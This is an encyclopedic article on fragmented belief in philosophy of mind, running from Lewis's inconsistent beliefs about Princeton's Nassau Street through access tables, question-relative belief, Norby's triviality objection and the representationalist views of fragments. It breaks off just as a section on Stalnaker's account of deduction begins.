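# Fragmented belief and compartmentalized reasoning

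## What does it mean to say that a mind holds separate bodies of belief?

Fragmentation is the view, in philosophy of mind and epistemology, that a person's beliefs are divided into separate bodies, called fragments, which need not agree with one another and which the person need not combine. Each fragment is internally consistent and is active when it guides the person's reasoning and behaviour, which it does in some circumstances but not others. In *The fragmented mind* (2021), a collection of papers on the subject, Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri treat "fragmented" and "compartmentalized" as synonyms. It is more useful to reserve "compartment" for a fragment that someone keeps separate on purpose, because in the standard cases the separation is not deliberate and the person has usually not noticed it.

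The American philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker founded the view. Its best-known example is Lewis's own mistake about the geography of Princeton, where he taught.

### Nassau Street and the railroad

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis reported that he once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees.

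The three sentences cannot all be true if "roughly" allows an error of at most 20 degrees. Exact east-west and north-south lines meet at 90 degrees. Even if the street and the railroad each deviate from those lines by 20 degrees towards each other, the angle between them is still 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, which is too large for them to be roughly parallel. The smallest tolerance at which all three sentences could be true is 30 degrees, because the street and the railroad could then each be 30 degrees off and be 30 degrees apart. Any two of the sentences are compatible even with a tolerance of 20 degrees.

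Lewis was interested in how little trouble the inconsistency caused. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called *ex falso quodlibet*. Someone who believed the three sentences, and everything that follows from them, would believe that Princeton is on the moon. Lewis did not believe that. He did not even believe the three sentences joined by "and", a blatant absurdity he would have rejected on sight. He believed each sentence but not their conjunction, and still got around town well enough, which raises the question of what sort of state he was in.

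### The unified picture

The usual models of belief don't allow for separate bodies of belief. They go back to a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer" in *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript published after his death. The unified picture adds that a person has only one such map at a time. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, defines this picture as the view that an ordinary person's beliefs operate under a single system, which guides all of her goal-directed behaviour at any given time.

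Maps are an attractive model of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* gives the example of moving a mountain northwards on a map, which automatically changes the distance from the mountain to the coast and the direction from the mountain to the oasis. People's beliefs often seem to adjust in the same way. But, as the entry also notes, it is unclear how a map could represent inconsistent beliefs, unless a person can have several maps.

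Philosophers make the metaphor precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. If *B* is the set of all worlds that a person has not ruled out, the person believes a sentence when it is true at every world in *B*. Someone who believes that Nassau Street runs east-west has ruled out every world where it runs some other way, but may have left open what the weather is like.

In this model, a body of belief has closure, which means it contains everything that follows logically from it. Suppose that *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" are both true at every world in *B*. Then *Q* is also true at every world in *B*, since a world where *Q* was false would make one of the other two false. The person therefore believes *Q*, whether or not she has ever considered the two premises together. The same goes for the consequences of *Q*, and for their consequences in turn. Believing every logical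 consequence of what one believes is called logical omniscience, and nobody is logically omniscient. If mathematical truths hold at every possible world, as most users of the model assume, logical omniscience also includes believing every mathematical theorem.

The model also requires a person's beliefs to be consistent, with one exception. No world makes all three of Lewis's sentences true, so only the empty set of worlds could represent someone who believes all three. But the empty set represents a person who believes everything, because with no worlds in *B*, no sentence can be false at any of them. The model can therefore represent people whose beliefs are consistent and people who believe everything, but not Lewis, who held inconsistent beliefs without believing everything.

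Replacing belief with credence, as many philosophers do, does not solve the problem. Credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. At most two of the three sentences can be true together, so a coherent person's credences in them add up to at most 2. At least one of those credences must then be two-thirds or lower, so Lewis could not have been coherent and sure of all three.

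A less demanding approach starts from a list of what a person explicitly believes. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) calls this list a "belief base" and counts whatever follows from it as implicit belief. The base need not be closed under logical consequence, so a student who has learned the axioms of geometry can be said to believe the theorems only implicitly. This removes much of the problem of logical omniscience, but it does not help with the Nassau Street example. The three sentences are inconsistent, so if they were all in one base, everything would follow from it and Lewis would implicitly believe everything. Lorini in fact restricts the logic to consistent bases.

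Andy Egan's *Seeing and believing* (2008) describes the idealized believer of philosophers' models as having a single, consistent, deductively closed body of belief that guides all of her deliberate actions all the time. Consistency and closure are conditions on what the body of belief contains, while the last condition concerns what it does. Fragmentation starts by giving up this last condition, the assumption that all of a person's beliefs are, in Egan's phrase, "always on". The more obvious change would be to give up only closure, because it leads to logical omniscience, which is a glaring fault in the model.

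### Two maps and a rule

Lewis thought his beliefs had broken into partly overlapping fragments. Different fragments were active in different situations, and they were never all active at once. The sentence about the street belonged to one fragment, the sentence about the railroad belonged to another, and the sentence that the two were parallel belonged to both.

In terms of worlds, this means that two sets represent Lewis's beliefs, whereas the unified picture uses one. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) drops the "roughly" for simplicity. One set contains only worlds where the street and the railroad both run east-west, and the other contains only worlds where both run north-south. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which belief is an atlas and a person steers by different maps at different times. If we restore Lewis's tolerance, each map becomes slightly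 vaguer. In the street fragment's worlds, the street runs within 20 degrees of east-west and the railroad within 20 degrees of the street, so the railroad may be up to 40 degrees off east-west but is still at least 50 degrees from north-south.

Lewis's rule is that a person believes a sentence overall if and only if at least one fragment of her belief system implies it by itself.

| Sentence | Does the street fragment imply it? | Does the railroad fragment imply it? | Did Lewis believe it? |
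|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east-west | yes | no | yes |
| The railroad runs roughly north-south | no | yes | yes |
| The two are roughly parallel | yes | yes | yes |
| The railroad does not run roughly north-south | yes | no | yes |
| The street runs roughly east-west and the railroad runs roughly north-south | no | no | no |
| All three of Lewis's sentences, joined by "and" | no | no | no |

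The last line is the result Lewis wanted. Each fragment is consistent, so it contains some possible worlds, but the conjunction of all three sentences is true at no world, so neither fragment implies it. Two other lines are less expected. Lewis believed that the railroad ran north-south and also believed that it did not, because the street fragment rules it out. He also failed to believe that the street ran east-west while the railroad ran north-south, although this is consistent and many towns are laid out that way. The street fragment implies the first half of that sentence and rules out the second, and the railroad fragment does the reverse.

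The rule implies that an inference from a single premise is always safe. Suppose that a person believes *P*, and that *P* implies *Q*. By the rule, some fragment has *P* true at all of its worlds. *Q* is true at every world where *P* is true, so the same fragment has *Q* true at all of its worlds, and the person believes *Q*. An inference from two premises can fail because one fragment may supply *P* and another may supply *R*, with no single fragment that implies what *P* and *R* imply together. The inference is safe when one fragment supplies both premises. "The street runs east-west" and "the two are parallel" are both in the street fragment, so Lewis could safely conclude from them that the railroad ran nowhere near north-south. But a person cannot count on the premises sharing a fragment, and even the inference from two sentences to their conjunction can fail.

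Lewis used that last point against one defence of relevant logic. Relevant logicians reject some classical inferences because the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion. According to this defence, a body of information may contain both a sentence and its negation and still be useful, but *ex falso quodlibet* would make it useless by letting anything follow from it, so a decent logic must forbid that inference and others like it. Lewis agreed that inconsistent information can be useful, whether in data banks, encyclopedias, works of fiction or people's beliefs, but he denied that irrelevant inferences did the damage. Inferring a conjunction from its two conjuncts is as relevant as an inference could be, yet it fails when the conjuncts come from different fragments. Inferring any conclusion at all from the single premise "*A* and not *A*" is a paradigm of irrelevance, but it does no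 harm, since no consistent fragment ever implies the premise. We contain an inconsistency by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. Later in the paper, Lewis suggested looking for a defence of relevant logic in the ambiguity of language instead.

Lewis was not the first to use this technique. For the technical details he referred readers to Stanisław Jaśkowski's calculus for contradictory deductive systems, Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom's *The Logic of Inconsistency*, and P. K. Schotch and R. E. Jennings's "Inference and Necessity", but warned that they had somewhat different uses for it in mind. Jaśkowski, for instance, offered his "discursive logic" partly as a logic for ambiguous language. In this logic, an inference is valid if, whenever each premise is true on some reading of its words, the conclusion is also true on some reading. Different premises may need different readings.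 Lewis's rule has the same form, with fragments in place of readings.

Lewis did not claim that his rule was the only legitimate one. Its drawback is that a person can believe two things without believing both together. He considered a stricter rule, on which something is true according to the system only if every fragment implies it. Conjunction then works normally, but Lewis would not have believed that Nassau Street ran east-west, or that the railroad ran north-south. He would have believed only that they were parallel, and weaker things, such as that one or the other of the two directions was right. This seems a bad description of a man who would have told any visitor which way the street ran. Lewis doubted that any useful notion could count as true everything the system explicitly affirms, stop inconsistencies from spreading, and also let conjunction work in the ordinary way.

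He was also inclined to think that classical logic holds without restriction inside any single fragment, though he added that the view "would take some strenuous defending". If he was right, fragmentation limits logical omniscience but doesn't eliminate it, because a person still believes whatever follows from any one of her fragments. She can fail to believe what follows only from several fragments combined, and Stalnaker built his account of deduction on that gap.

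Lewis then noticed the conflict. He writes that his beliefs changed as soon as the fragments came together, and he came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. A line within the 20-degree tolerance of northeast-southwest is at least 25 degrees from both east-west and north-south, so his new opinion contradicts both of his old opinions about direction. He kept only the belief that the two were roughly parallel. Integration means bringing together beliefs from different fragments so that the person can draw conclusions from them jointly. Here the combined beliefs were contradictory, so Lewis had to give up at least one, and logic alone did not determine which. He could have kept his belief about the street's direction and changed the one about the railroad's, or kept both and dropped the belief that they were parallel. Lewis does not say what led him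 to the diagonal.

### Why one inconsistent map will not do

A defender of the unified picture can more simply keep the single body of belief and let it be inconsistent. They would also drop closure, the assumption that people believe everything their beliefs entail, so that the contradiction does not spread. Those who model belief with possible worlds can instead add impossible worlds, where contradictions are true. On this view, Lewis had one map of Princeton, which showed an impossible place.

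Egan replies that this gets the behaviour wrong. Lewis reported only his beliefs, so Egan invents a pattern of behaviour to match them. When someone asks this imagined Lewis the way north on Nassau Street, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he takes the street and the tracks to be parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles.

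It is hard to say how someone guided by a single inconsistent map would behave. A desire leads to action only in combination with some view of how to satisfy it, and there is no fact about which actions would satisfy a desire if a thing were both so and not so. Perhaps such a person would give up or pick directions at random. Lewis instead acts on the street like a man with a consistent but slightly wrong map of Princeton, and on the train like a man with a different consistent map. An observer would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two patterns of behavior. Two consistent maps would explain both patterns, neither of which a single inconsistent map can explain. Egan therefore concludes that unification is the problem, and that relaxing consistency and closure while keeping unification does not solve it.

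Egan's argument is a good one, but it works only against the view that a person has a single inconsistent body of belief, all of which is in use all the time. It does not rule out a single inconsistent body of belief from which a person retrieves only a part, usually a consistent one, on any given occasion. That proposal hardly differs from fragmentation, however, since it gives up the idea that all the beliefs are always in use. Lewis left room for it when he wrote that something about how the information is stored, or something about how it is used, keeps it from appearing all at once.

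Philosophers disagree about how far fragments must be real structures in the mind. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe which information a person can use for which purpose, and stay neutral about the mental mechanisms behind it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, aim to describe those mechanisms. They invite readers who reserve the word "belief" for respectable, considered opinions to read "information" instead, because the question of how the mind organizes what it stores is the same under either name. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that in the usual philosophical contexts talk of fragments refers to nothing psychological.

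A full description of Lewis must also specify when each fragment is active. Egan imagines a counterpart who has the same two maps but uses them the other way round, steering by the north-south map on Nassau Street and by the east-west map on the train. The two men would point in different directions on the same corner. One way to specify when each map is active is with what Elga and Rayo call an access table, which pairs situations with the information available in them.

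### Ignorance, doubt and changes of mind

Several more familiar conditions can be mistaken for fragmentation, most easily plain ignorance. Egan separates the two with a case that a friend from graduate school passed on as a true story.

Someone is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house goes out. They conclude that they can't watch the film anymore and go upstairs to check email on the computer. The computer doesn't turn on, and they are embarrassed to realize that it needs power too.

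Egan's friend had the information that the power was out, that a power cut to the house cuts off the computer, and that the computer cannot run without power, but did not use it. Someone who did not know that the computer needed electricity would have found the dead computer puzzling and learned something from it. If asked a minute earlier whether a power cut that stops the television also stops the computer, that person would have had to guess, while the friend would have answered at once, with some impatience at the question. Lai describes a similar case in which an email announces that afternoon classes are cancelled because of severe weather. The recipient walks happily to the gym, finds it shut because of the same weather, and says, "Of course, it's closed."

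The premises in this case are all true, so none of them conflict, and together they imply a conclusion that the person does not draw in time. Lewis's rule covers this case as easily as it covers Nassau Street. According to one of Egan's suggestions, the fragment containing the person's beliefs about the television was updated with news of the power cut, but the fragment containing the beliefs about the computer was not. The inference needs premises from both, so neither fragment implies the conclusion. But walking upstairs to check email requires expecting the computer to work, not just lacking the belief that it is dead. The fragment that guided the trip must therefore have included that expectation, which conflicted with what the person's other beliefs implied, even though the person had never affirmed two contradictory sentences.

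The person went upstairs as part of a plan, and the ordinary explanation of that plan is that they wanted to read email and thought they could do so on the computer. A defender of the unified picture may want to call the trip a lapse that no belief explains, but Egan thinks this implausible, and it does sound wrong. If the person's one body of belief includes the fact that the computer is dead, their beliefs can't explain the trip, and if it leaves that fact out, they can't explain the forehead-slapping. A single anecdote cannot show how common such cases are, but it does show that "she didn't know" is sometimes a poor description of someone who failed to use a fact.

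Fragmented belief also differs from doubt. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, and just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat face without a beard. Her behaviour doesn't fit the description that she is very uncertain whether the culprit had a beard, or that she suspends judgement, because an uncertain witness would hesitate, hedge or decline to answer, and she does none of these on either occasion. It also isn't enough to say that she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't. That would be equally true of a second witness in Elga and Rayo's discussion, who picks out beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones, yet the two witnesses would make opposite choices at the same line-up.

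The same holds for Lewis in Egan's story. If he had been unsure which way Nassau Street ran, he would have hesitated when someone asked him which way was north. We can see the difference in the model by combining the worlds from both of his fragments into one set and treating that set as a single map. The map represents a man who is sure that the street and the railroad are parallel but has no idea which of two ways they run. The stricter rule, which counts only what every fragment implies, gives exactly the same result. That result fairly summarizes what Lewis's fragments agreed on, but it misdescribes how he would act on any particular corner, where he was sure of his directions.

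The remaining suggestion is that Lewis kept changing his mind. The unified picture allows for such changes, because it requires only that a person have one map at a time. Egan grants this, but adds that the later map must then come from the earlier one by some plausible series of updates. Lewis goes through no such series, since he receives no evidence between Nassau Street and the train that the town has turned through ninety degrees, and none on his way home that it has turned back. He also has both dispositions at once: before he leaves the house in the morning, it is already true that he would point one way on the street and the other way on the train.

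One could still insist that Lewis at home has no belief about where north lies relative to the street, and acquires one each time a situation calls for it. Elga and Rayo discuss this move using the example of a man who can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but cannot give her name when he hears the number. They ask what about the man beforehand explains why he could answer one question quickly and the other not at all. If nothing does, then his memories form no part of his state of mind, which is absurd. If he had the memory all along, and it becomes a belief only when the right question calls it up, then a description of his mind has to include which questions call up which memories. The proposal then makes what a person has to go on depend on her situation, which is what it was supposed to avoid.

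## What decides which beliefs are at work at a given moment?

Lewis and the counterpart who swaps his two maps of Princeton have the same fragments, so a list of fragments does not distinguish them. Egan therefore suggests describing a mind with pairs, in which the first member gives a fragment's content and the second gives the behaviour it guides. He leaves open what the second member should be, but mentions questions, tasks, physical locations and incoming stimuli as candidates.

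The type of situation probably isn't enough to determine which beliefs are at work, because two fragments can be active at once. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, whom he calls Ron. Ron sits in the common room of his house and plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One body of belief explains his moves and another explains his advice, even though he does both in the same place at the same time. A theory of fragmented belief therefore has to specify which kinds of behaviour each fragment guides in which circumstances.

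### Access tables

Elga and Rayo use an access table, in which each row pairs an elicitation condition (a question, task or choice situation) with the information immediately available to the person under it. They introduce the idea with "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number. Computer hackers prized these in the early 1980s, before anyone could look up telephone numbers online. An ordinary phone book contains the same entries, but a hacker would have had to read hundreds of pages of it to find out whose number 545-3899 was.

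Memory works similarly. Elga and Rayo describe a man named Jack who can recall his neighbour Beatrice Ogden's apartment number, 23-H, when given her name, but can't recall her name when given the number. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and insists that he knows the name, but he can't produce it.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
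| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Roughly, the table predicts that a person will act in the way that would satisfy her desires if the information in the relevant row were true. For example, Jack can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but when he stands outside 23-H, he can't call her by name.

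Under Lewis's rule, Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, since one fragment that implies it is enough. Elga and Rayo find that rule tempting but do not endorse it. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions to act and react, and they say a person has the belief when that person's table predicts enough of the cluster. They do not specify how much is enough, and they think the relation between belief and access is too messy for any simple principle.

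Elga and Rayo also use access tables to explain sudden insight. It usually takes some thought to find an English word that ends in the letters MT, although any fluent reader already knows the answer, "dreamt", and how to spell it. A reader told beforehand that "dreamt" ends in MT might have thought, "I knew that already." Elga and Rayo's explanation is that the reader had the information but could not use it to answer this question, and that solving the puzzle adds it to the row where it was missing. Some philosophers would say that the solver also acquires new information. Elga and Rayo doubt this, though they do not argue the point there.

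To represent the beliefs of the witness to a crime, who is sure of two incompatible faces, we need a table with conflicting rows. The last column of the table below adds the second witness, whose dispositions are the reverse of hers.

| Elicitation condition | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the culprit by sight | He had a thin, bearded face | He had no beard |
| Helping to produce a sketch | He had a fat, beardless face | He had a beard |

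Both witnesses are confused about the beard, but the table also shows how each of them is confused.

Which beliefs are at work can also depend on how a person gives her answer. Elga and Rayo cite D.F., a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition. She was very poor at describing or demonstrating the angle of a slot, yet could post a card through it without error. Many people who tie their shoes every day cannot say whether they loop the lace around their right thumb until they go through the motions. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride.

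Not everyone accepts that such cases reveal something about the structure of a mind. Egan describes Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name was Gretl. He holds that the two questions require exactly the same information. Aronowitz (2023), in a review of Borgoni and colleagues' collection for the *Philosophical Review*, replies that asking whether the name was Gretl supplies information that the open question does not, so a person can answer with much less knowledge. If Lucille remembered only that the name began with A, she could still answer no. Aronowitz also objects to treating an informative question in an access table like any other condition that affects recall, such as spinning in a circle.

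She is right about Gretl, and the same point weakens the "dreamt" example, since anyone who hears the announcement is given the word and only has to check its spelling. Jack's case holds up better because both of his questions are open, and each gives him half of the fact and requires him to supply the other half. The point hardly affects the witness example. Seeing faces might make the witness more accurate at a line-up, but it does not explain why she confidently describes a beardless man to the sketch artist.

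### Belief relative to a question

Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, develops the idea of an atlas by making belief relative to questions. He treats a question as a partition of the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. In an example from Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, "Is it raining outside?" divides the worlds into those where it is raining and those where it isn't, regardless of how they otherwise differ. Relative to a question, a person's belief state consists of the cells she has not ruled out. She believes a proposition relative to that question if the proposition is at least a partial answer to it and is true in all of those cells.

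Jack fits this model. Suppose that each apartment has one resident. The question "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" divides the possible worlds into one cell for each apartment, while "Who lives in 23-H?" divides them into one cell for each possible resident. The worlds where Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H form a cell of both partitions. Jack has ruled out every other cell of the first partition but far fewer cells of the second. He therefore believes that she lives in 23-H relative to the first question but not relative to the second.

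A mind has good reason to use coarse partitions. Singling out one cell among eight takes three yes-or-no distinctions, while singling out one among a thousand takes ten. Murillo Vargas adds that a process has less to compute if it works only on the cells of a question rather than on every possibility. Questions also have logical relations to one another, which a miscellaneous list of elicitation conditions lacks. For instance, an answer to "Who lives in each apartment?" contains an answer to "Who lives in 23-H?"

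But people act without anyone asking them anything, so the account needs a link between questions and choices. In *Questions in Action* (2022), Hoek proposes that a choice raises a question, and the person acts on her answer to it. When Jack decides which door to knock on to see Beatrice Ogden, the choice raises the question of where she lives, which he can answer. Hoek represents the whole belief state as a web of questions and answers, and aims to predict the decisions of people who don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, or whose beliefs are even inconsistent.

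In *Idle Questions*, Kipper and colleagues (2024) argue that Hoek's link between belief and action is too rigid, and that his account faces problems of logical omniscience very similar to those it is meant to solve. Such problems could arise within a single question. For example, if a question is fine-grained enough to distinguish every position on a chessboard, an answer to it already settles whether White can force a win from that position, which the person may be unable to work out. Kipper and colleagues respond by sketching a more general version of the account rather than rejecting question-relative belief altogether.

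### Which fragments does new evidence change?

A model of when each fragment is active leaves open how the fragments change. The simplest assumption is that a person updates all of them on everything she learns. Egan argues that updating this way would tend to erase fragmentation.

Lucille's case shows why. Let *G* be the set of worlds where the youngest child is called Gretl, and let *F* be the fragment that guides her when someone asks for the name. *F* contains worlds with several different names. Suppose the fragment she uses when someone suggests "Gretl" is *F* ∩ *G*, which contains only the Gretl worlds in *F*. She now watches the film again and notices the name. Updating removes every world where the new information is false, so *F* becomes *F* ∩ *G*, while the other fragment stays the same. The two fragments are now identical, so Lucille should be able to answer either question from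 then on. But people often learn a name and still cannot produce it on request.

Uniform updating would also make it hard to explain how Lucille became fragmented. She presumably learned the name from the film, and if she had updated every fragment then, the name would have been available for every purpose. Egan concludes that some fragment must have missed the update, but Lucille could have updated them all and later forgotten the name for only some purposes. The model would then need an explanation of this uneven forgetting.

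An incomplete update could also explain the trip to the computer during the power cut. Someone may also learn *P*, use it to draw several conclusions, and then give *P* up after discovering that the evidence for it was worthless, but keep some of the conclusions. To represent such cases, Egan adds an element to the model that specifies which evidence each fragment is sensitive to.

How far an update should spread is a separate matter. In their paper on logical omniscience, Elga and Rayo describe logical progress as making a newly discovered entailment available in every row of the table. Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) calls this "super demanding". Egan thinks we might require only that the active fragment respect the entailment, or give people more credit the more widely the entailment spreads.

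### Norby's objection

So far, "active" has meant that a fragment guides reasoning or behaviour. Norby argues that this definition leaves the theory with nothing to say.

Norby begins with the principle that a fragmentationist needs to connect belief with behaviour: if you believe *p*, then whenever the fragment containing that belief is active, you are disposed to reason and behave as if *p* is true. He finds no account of what makes a fragment active except that it guides behaviour, and a fragment that guides your behaviour is one that disposes you to act as if its contents are true. Under that definition, the principle reduces to the claim that when you are disposed to behave as if *p* is true, you are disposed to behave as if *p* is true, which is undeniable but predicts nothing.

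Psychology offers a definition of activation that doesn't require a belief to guide anything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a belief as activated when, for example, its content enters working memory. Norby argues that people often activate knowledge in this sense and then fail to use it, so under this definition the principle would be false rather than trivial.

Another repair is to list the actual conditions under which people use a belief. Psychologists know a good deal about these conditions, which include how recently and how often a person has retrieved a memory, and whether something in her surroundings cues it. For example, you might recall the capital of Oregon only when you see "Sal_". But Norby thinks that once we have these generalizations, they provide the whole explanation, so fragments are superfluous.

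The conditions also don't divide memory into parts that could serve as fragments. Norby imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind her of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders, even if a single memory system stores all of it. Her fragments would then not match the divisions of memory that psychologists recognize.

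The fragmentationist can retreat to a weaker principle, that if you believe *p*, you will behave as if *p* is true in some circumstances. This principle has some content, but Norby argues that it does not distinguish belief from acceptance. You accept something, in Stalnaker's sense, when you treat it as true for some purpose, and you can do that while knowing it is false. Suppose a friend tells you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know the man's tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were because you want to hear about the hat. You behave as if the tooth is gold in some circumstances, here during the conversation, without believing that it is.

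Norby expects a theory of belief to identify the special role that belief has in thought and action, but the weak principle also fits acceptance, pretence and assumptions made for the sake of argument. The unified picture avoids this problem because it requires a believer to behave as if *p* is true across a wide range of ordinary situations, which someone who merely accepts *p* does not do. Norby concedes that the unified picture does not account for people with inconsistent maps of their own town.

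### Limits on how finely to divide situations

Fragmentationists share the worry about triviality. Egan remarks in his comments that some pairing of information with choice situations will always match what a person does. If the witness had picked a bearded man on Monday, a beardless man on Tuesday and a bearded man again on Wednesday, a table with a row for each day would fit her choices perfectly. But such a table could fit any other sequence of choices, and it would not help predict her choice on Thursday.

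Elga and Rayo respond by restricting the elicitation conditions. These must be fine-grained enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse-grained enough that the table remains a reasonably systematic description. The person need not have stored the information explicitly. In a comparison Elga and Rayo take from the logician Rohit Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly need not care whether the shop had it in stock or printed it to order.

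This answers a good part of the objection. "Recognizing the culprit by sight" describes a type of situation without mentioning beards or what the witness will do. The row therefore predicts whom she will pick from a future line-up, and her choice could prove it wrong. Norby's principle became a tautology because he defined a fragment's activity by the behaviour it was supposed to explain. An access table can avoid this by specifying its conditions independently of that behaviour.

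Norby could still say that the table merely lists conditions of retrieval, but we can also combine it with different desires to predict new behavior. If the witness decides to protect the culprit, the same two rows predict that she will pass over the thin, bearded man in the line-up and steer the sketch artist away from a fat, beardless face. We could not predict this from a list of her past choices. A more serious weakness is that "a good balance" gives little guidance, since two theorists could divide the same life into different situations and defend their tables equally well. Elga and Rayo accept that one may treat the tables simply as models and judge them by how fruitful they are.

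Their account of belief ascription also helps with acceptance. If you only accept that the man's tooth is gold, you have few of the dispositions that go with believing it. You would not tell the police to look for a gold tooth or bet that he has one. Even during the conversation, you may use your knowledge of the man's real teeth to work out whom your friend means. The drawback is that this reply, like the unified picture, treats relying on something in a wide range of situations as a mark of belief. Information that guides a person only in a narrow set of circumstances might then not count as a belief at all.

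One could instead distinguish belief from acceptance by how each arises. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, cites a common view that belief is involuntary and sensitive to evidence, whereas acceptance is a conscious act, tied to assertion, that may be guided by practical goals. Norby considers conditions on how each state arises and finds them insufficient, because the two also seem to differ in what they do.

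### Fragments as real structures

Elga and Rayo's reply belongs to one of two families of view that Aronowitz distinguishes. Dispositionalists hold that having a fragment consists in being disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs, while representationalists hold that a fragment is a real psychological entity. Aronowitz argues that triviality threatens only dispositionalism, because on the representationalist view the number of fragments a person has is a fact about her psychology, and theorists can't add more to fit the data.

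Representationalism about belief is the view that to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan among its advocates. It also lists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), who argue against the rival view that to believe something is to have certain dispositions.

The two families differ on what can count as a fragment. In Aronowitz's example, someone sees a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class and stores it apart from everything she already knows about pastries. A representationalist can call this a new fragment even if nothing in it contradicts her other beliefs, while a dispositionalist can do so only once some of her behaviour conflicts with the rest.

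Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer the most detailed version of the representationalist view. They treat fragments as separate data structures that the mind can access independently. A contradiction within one fragment triggers revision, but a contradiction between two fragments need not. A person normally updates one fragment at a time, and may have copies of the same belief in several. The more copies there are, the harder the belief is to change. On their account, this is why people may accept on experts' authority that there are algebras in which 2 + 2 need not equal 4, but are unlikely to accept from anyone that they are bad or stupid.

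The context determines which fragment is active. A new environment opens a new fragment, and returning to that environment reactivates it. This lets us define "active" without referring to the behaviour we want to explain. It also leads to the testable prediction that changing features of the context that are irrelevant to a task can change a person's answers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a range of psychological experiments in support.

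This answers the charge of triviality better than a balance between fine and coarse conditions does. But the theory leaves a good deal open about what counts as a change of context. To explain why people go on using a report after its retraction, Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the retraction was stored in a separate fragment, either because it did not concern causes or merely because some time had passed. Unless the theory specifies in advance which changes matter, it can explain almost any result afterwards. Egan also suspects that context is the wrong kind of trigger, because Ron plays chess and gives his advice in the same context.

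Norby's claim that separate cues can produce these patterns within a single store raises a further difficulty for Bendaña and Mandelbaum. They distinguish databases partly by how a person can access them, so they see no important difference between having two databases but reaching only one at a time and having one database but reaching only half of it. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to address the question of what evidence could distinguish a poor search from poor organization. This leaves them without an answer to Norby, who doubts that the store itself is divided. Their theory makes testable claims about when people use what they know, but confirming those claims would not show that the mind has separate stores.

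### In-between belief, alief and mental files

Other philosophers describe similar cases without fragments. Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equal, but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements of particular people are systematically racist. He says she is in between believing and not believing in equality, and that a full description of her would list which of the relevant dispositions she has. An access table gives much the same description, and adds the information that would make sense of each group of dispositions. Egan wonders how different the two approaches ultimately are, since Schwitzgebel also has to specify the circumstances in which Juliet reacts in each way.

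Tamar Gendler instead introduces a new kind of mental state. In one example, a traveller leaves home without her wallet and asks a friend for a loan. When the friend hands her the money, she reaches for her wallet to put the money away. Her request responds to evidence in a way that her reaching does not. Gendler attributes the reaching to an "alief", a more primitive and automatic state than a belief. Thompson points out that fragmentation does not require a new mental state, because it explains conflicting behaviour by several sets of ordinary beliefs. He opposes adding aliefs because existing distinctions between kinds of belief can probably explain such cases.

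Elga and Rayo can represent the traveller with a table, but they admit that it does not show whether one of her actions is more rational than the other. They also doubt that tables suit behaviour that makes no sense as a way of getting what a person wants. Thompson mentions a hiker who trembles on a sturdy transparent platform over the Grand Canyon while sincerely denying that she is afraid. Alief seems to explain the trembling better than fragmented belief does, since the trembling is not a means to anything. The trip upstairs to check email during the power cut was part of a plan, so fragmented belief explains it better.

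Mental files are easier to confuse with fragments. A file is the information a person associates with something when thinking of it in a particular way. In Aronowitz's example, someone has one file for Václav Havel the politician and another for Václav Havel the playwright, and does not realize they are the same man. Files differ in how the person thinks of their subject, whereas fragments differ in which propositions they contain. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez argues that the two have distinct and complementary roles, and defends a model of belief that includes both. He also sees a dilemma for both notions, which threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

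Lewis presumably thought of Nassau Street in the same way on both of his maps, so his beliefs about it could be fragmented even though he had only one file for it. Someone with two files for Havel can also use both in a single thought, as when she wonders whether the politician has ever met the playwright.

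## Does fragmentation explain why people miss what follows from their beliefs?

Stalnaker used fragments to explain inconsistent beliefs. In *Inquiry* (1984), he argued that they also explain how a person can fail to believe what follows from her own beliefs, and what she gains when she works it out.

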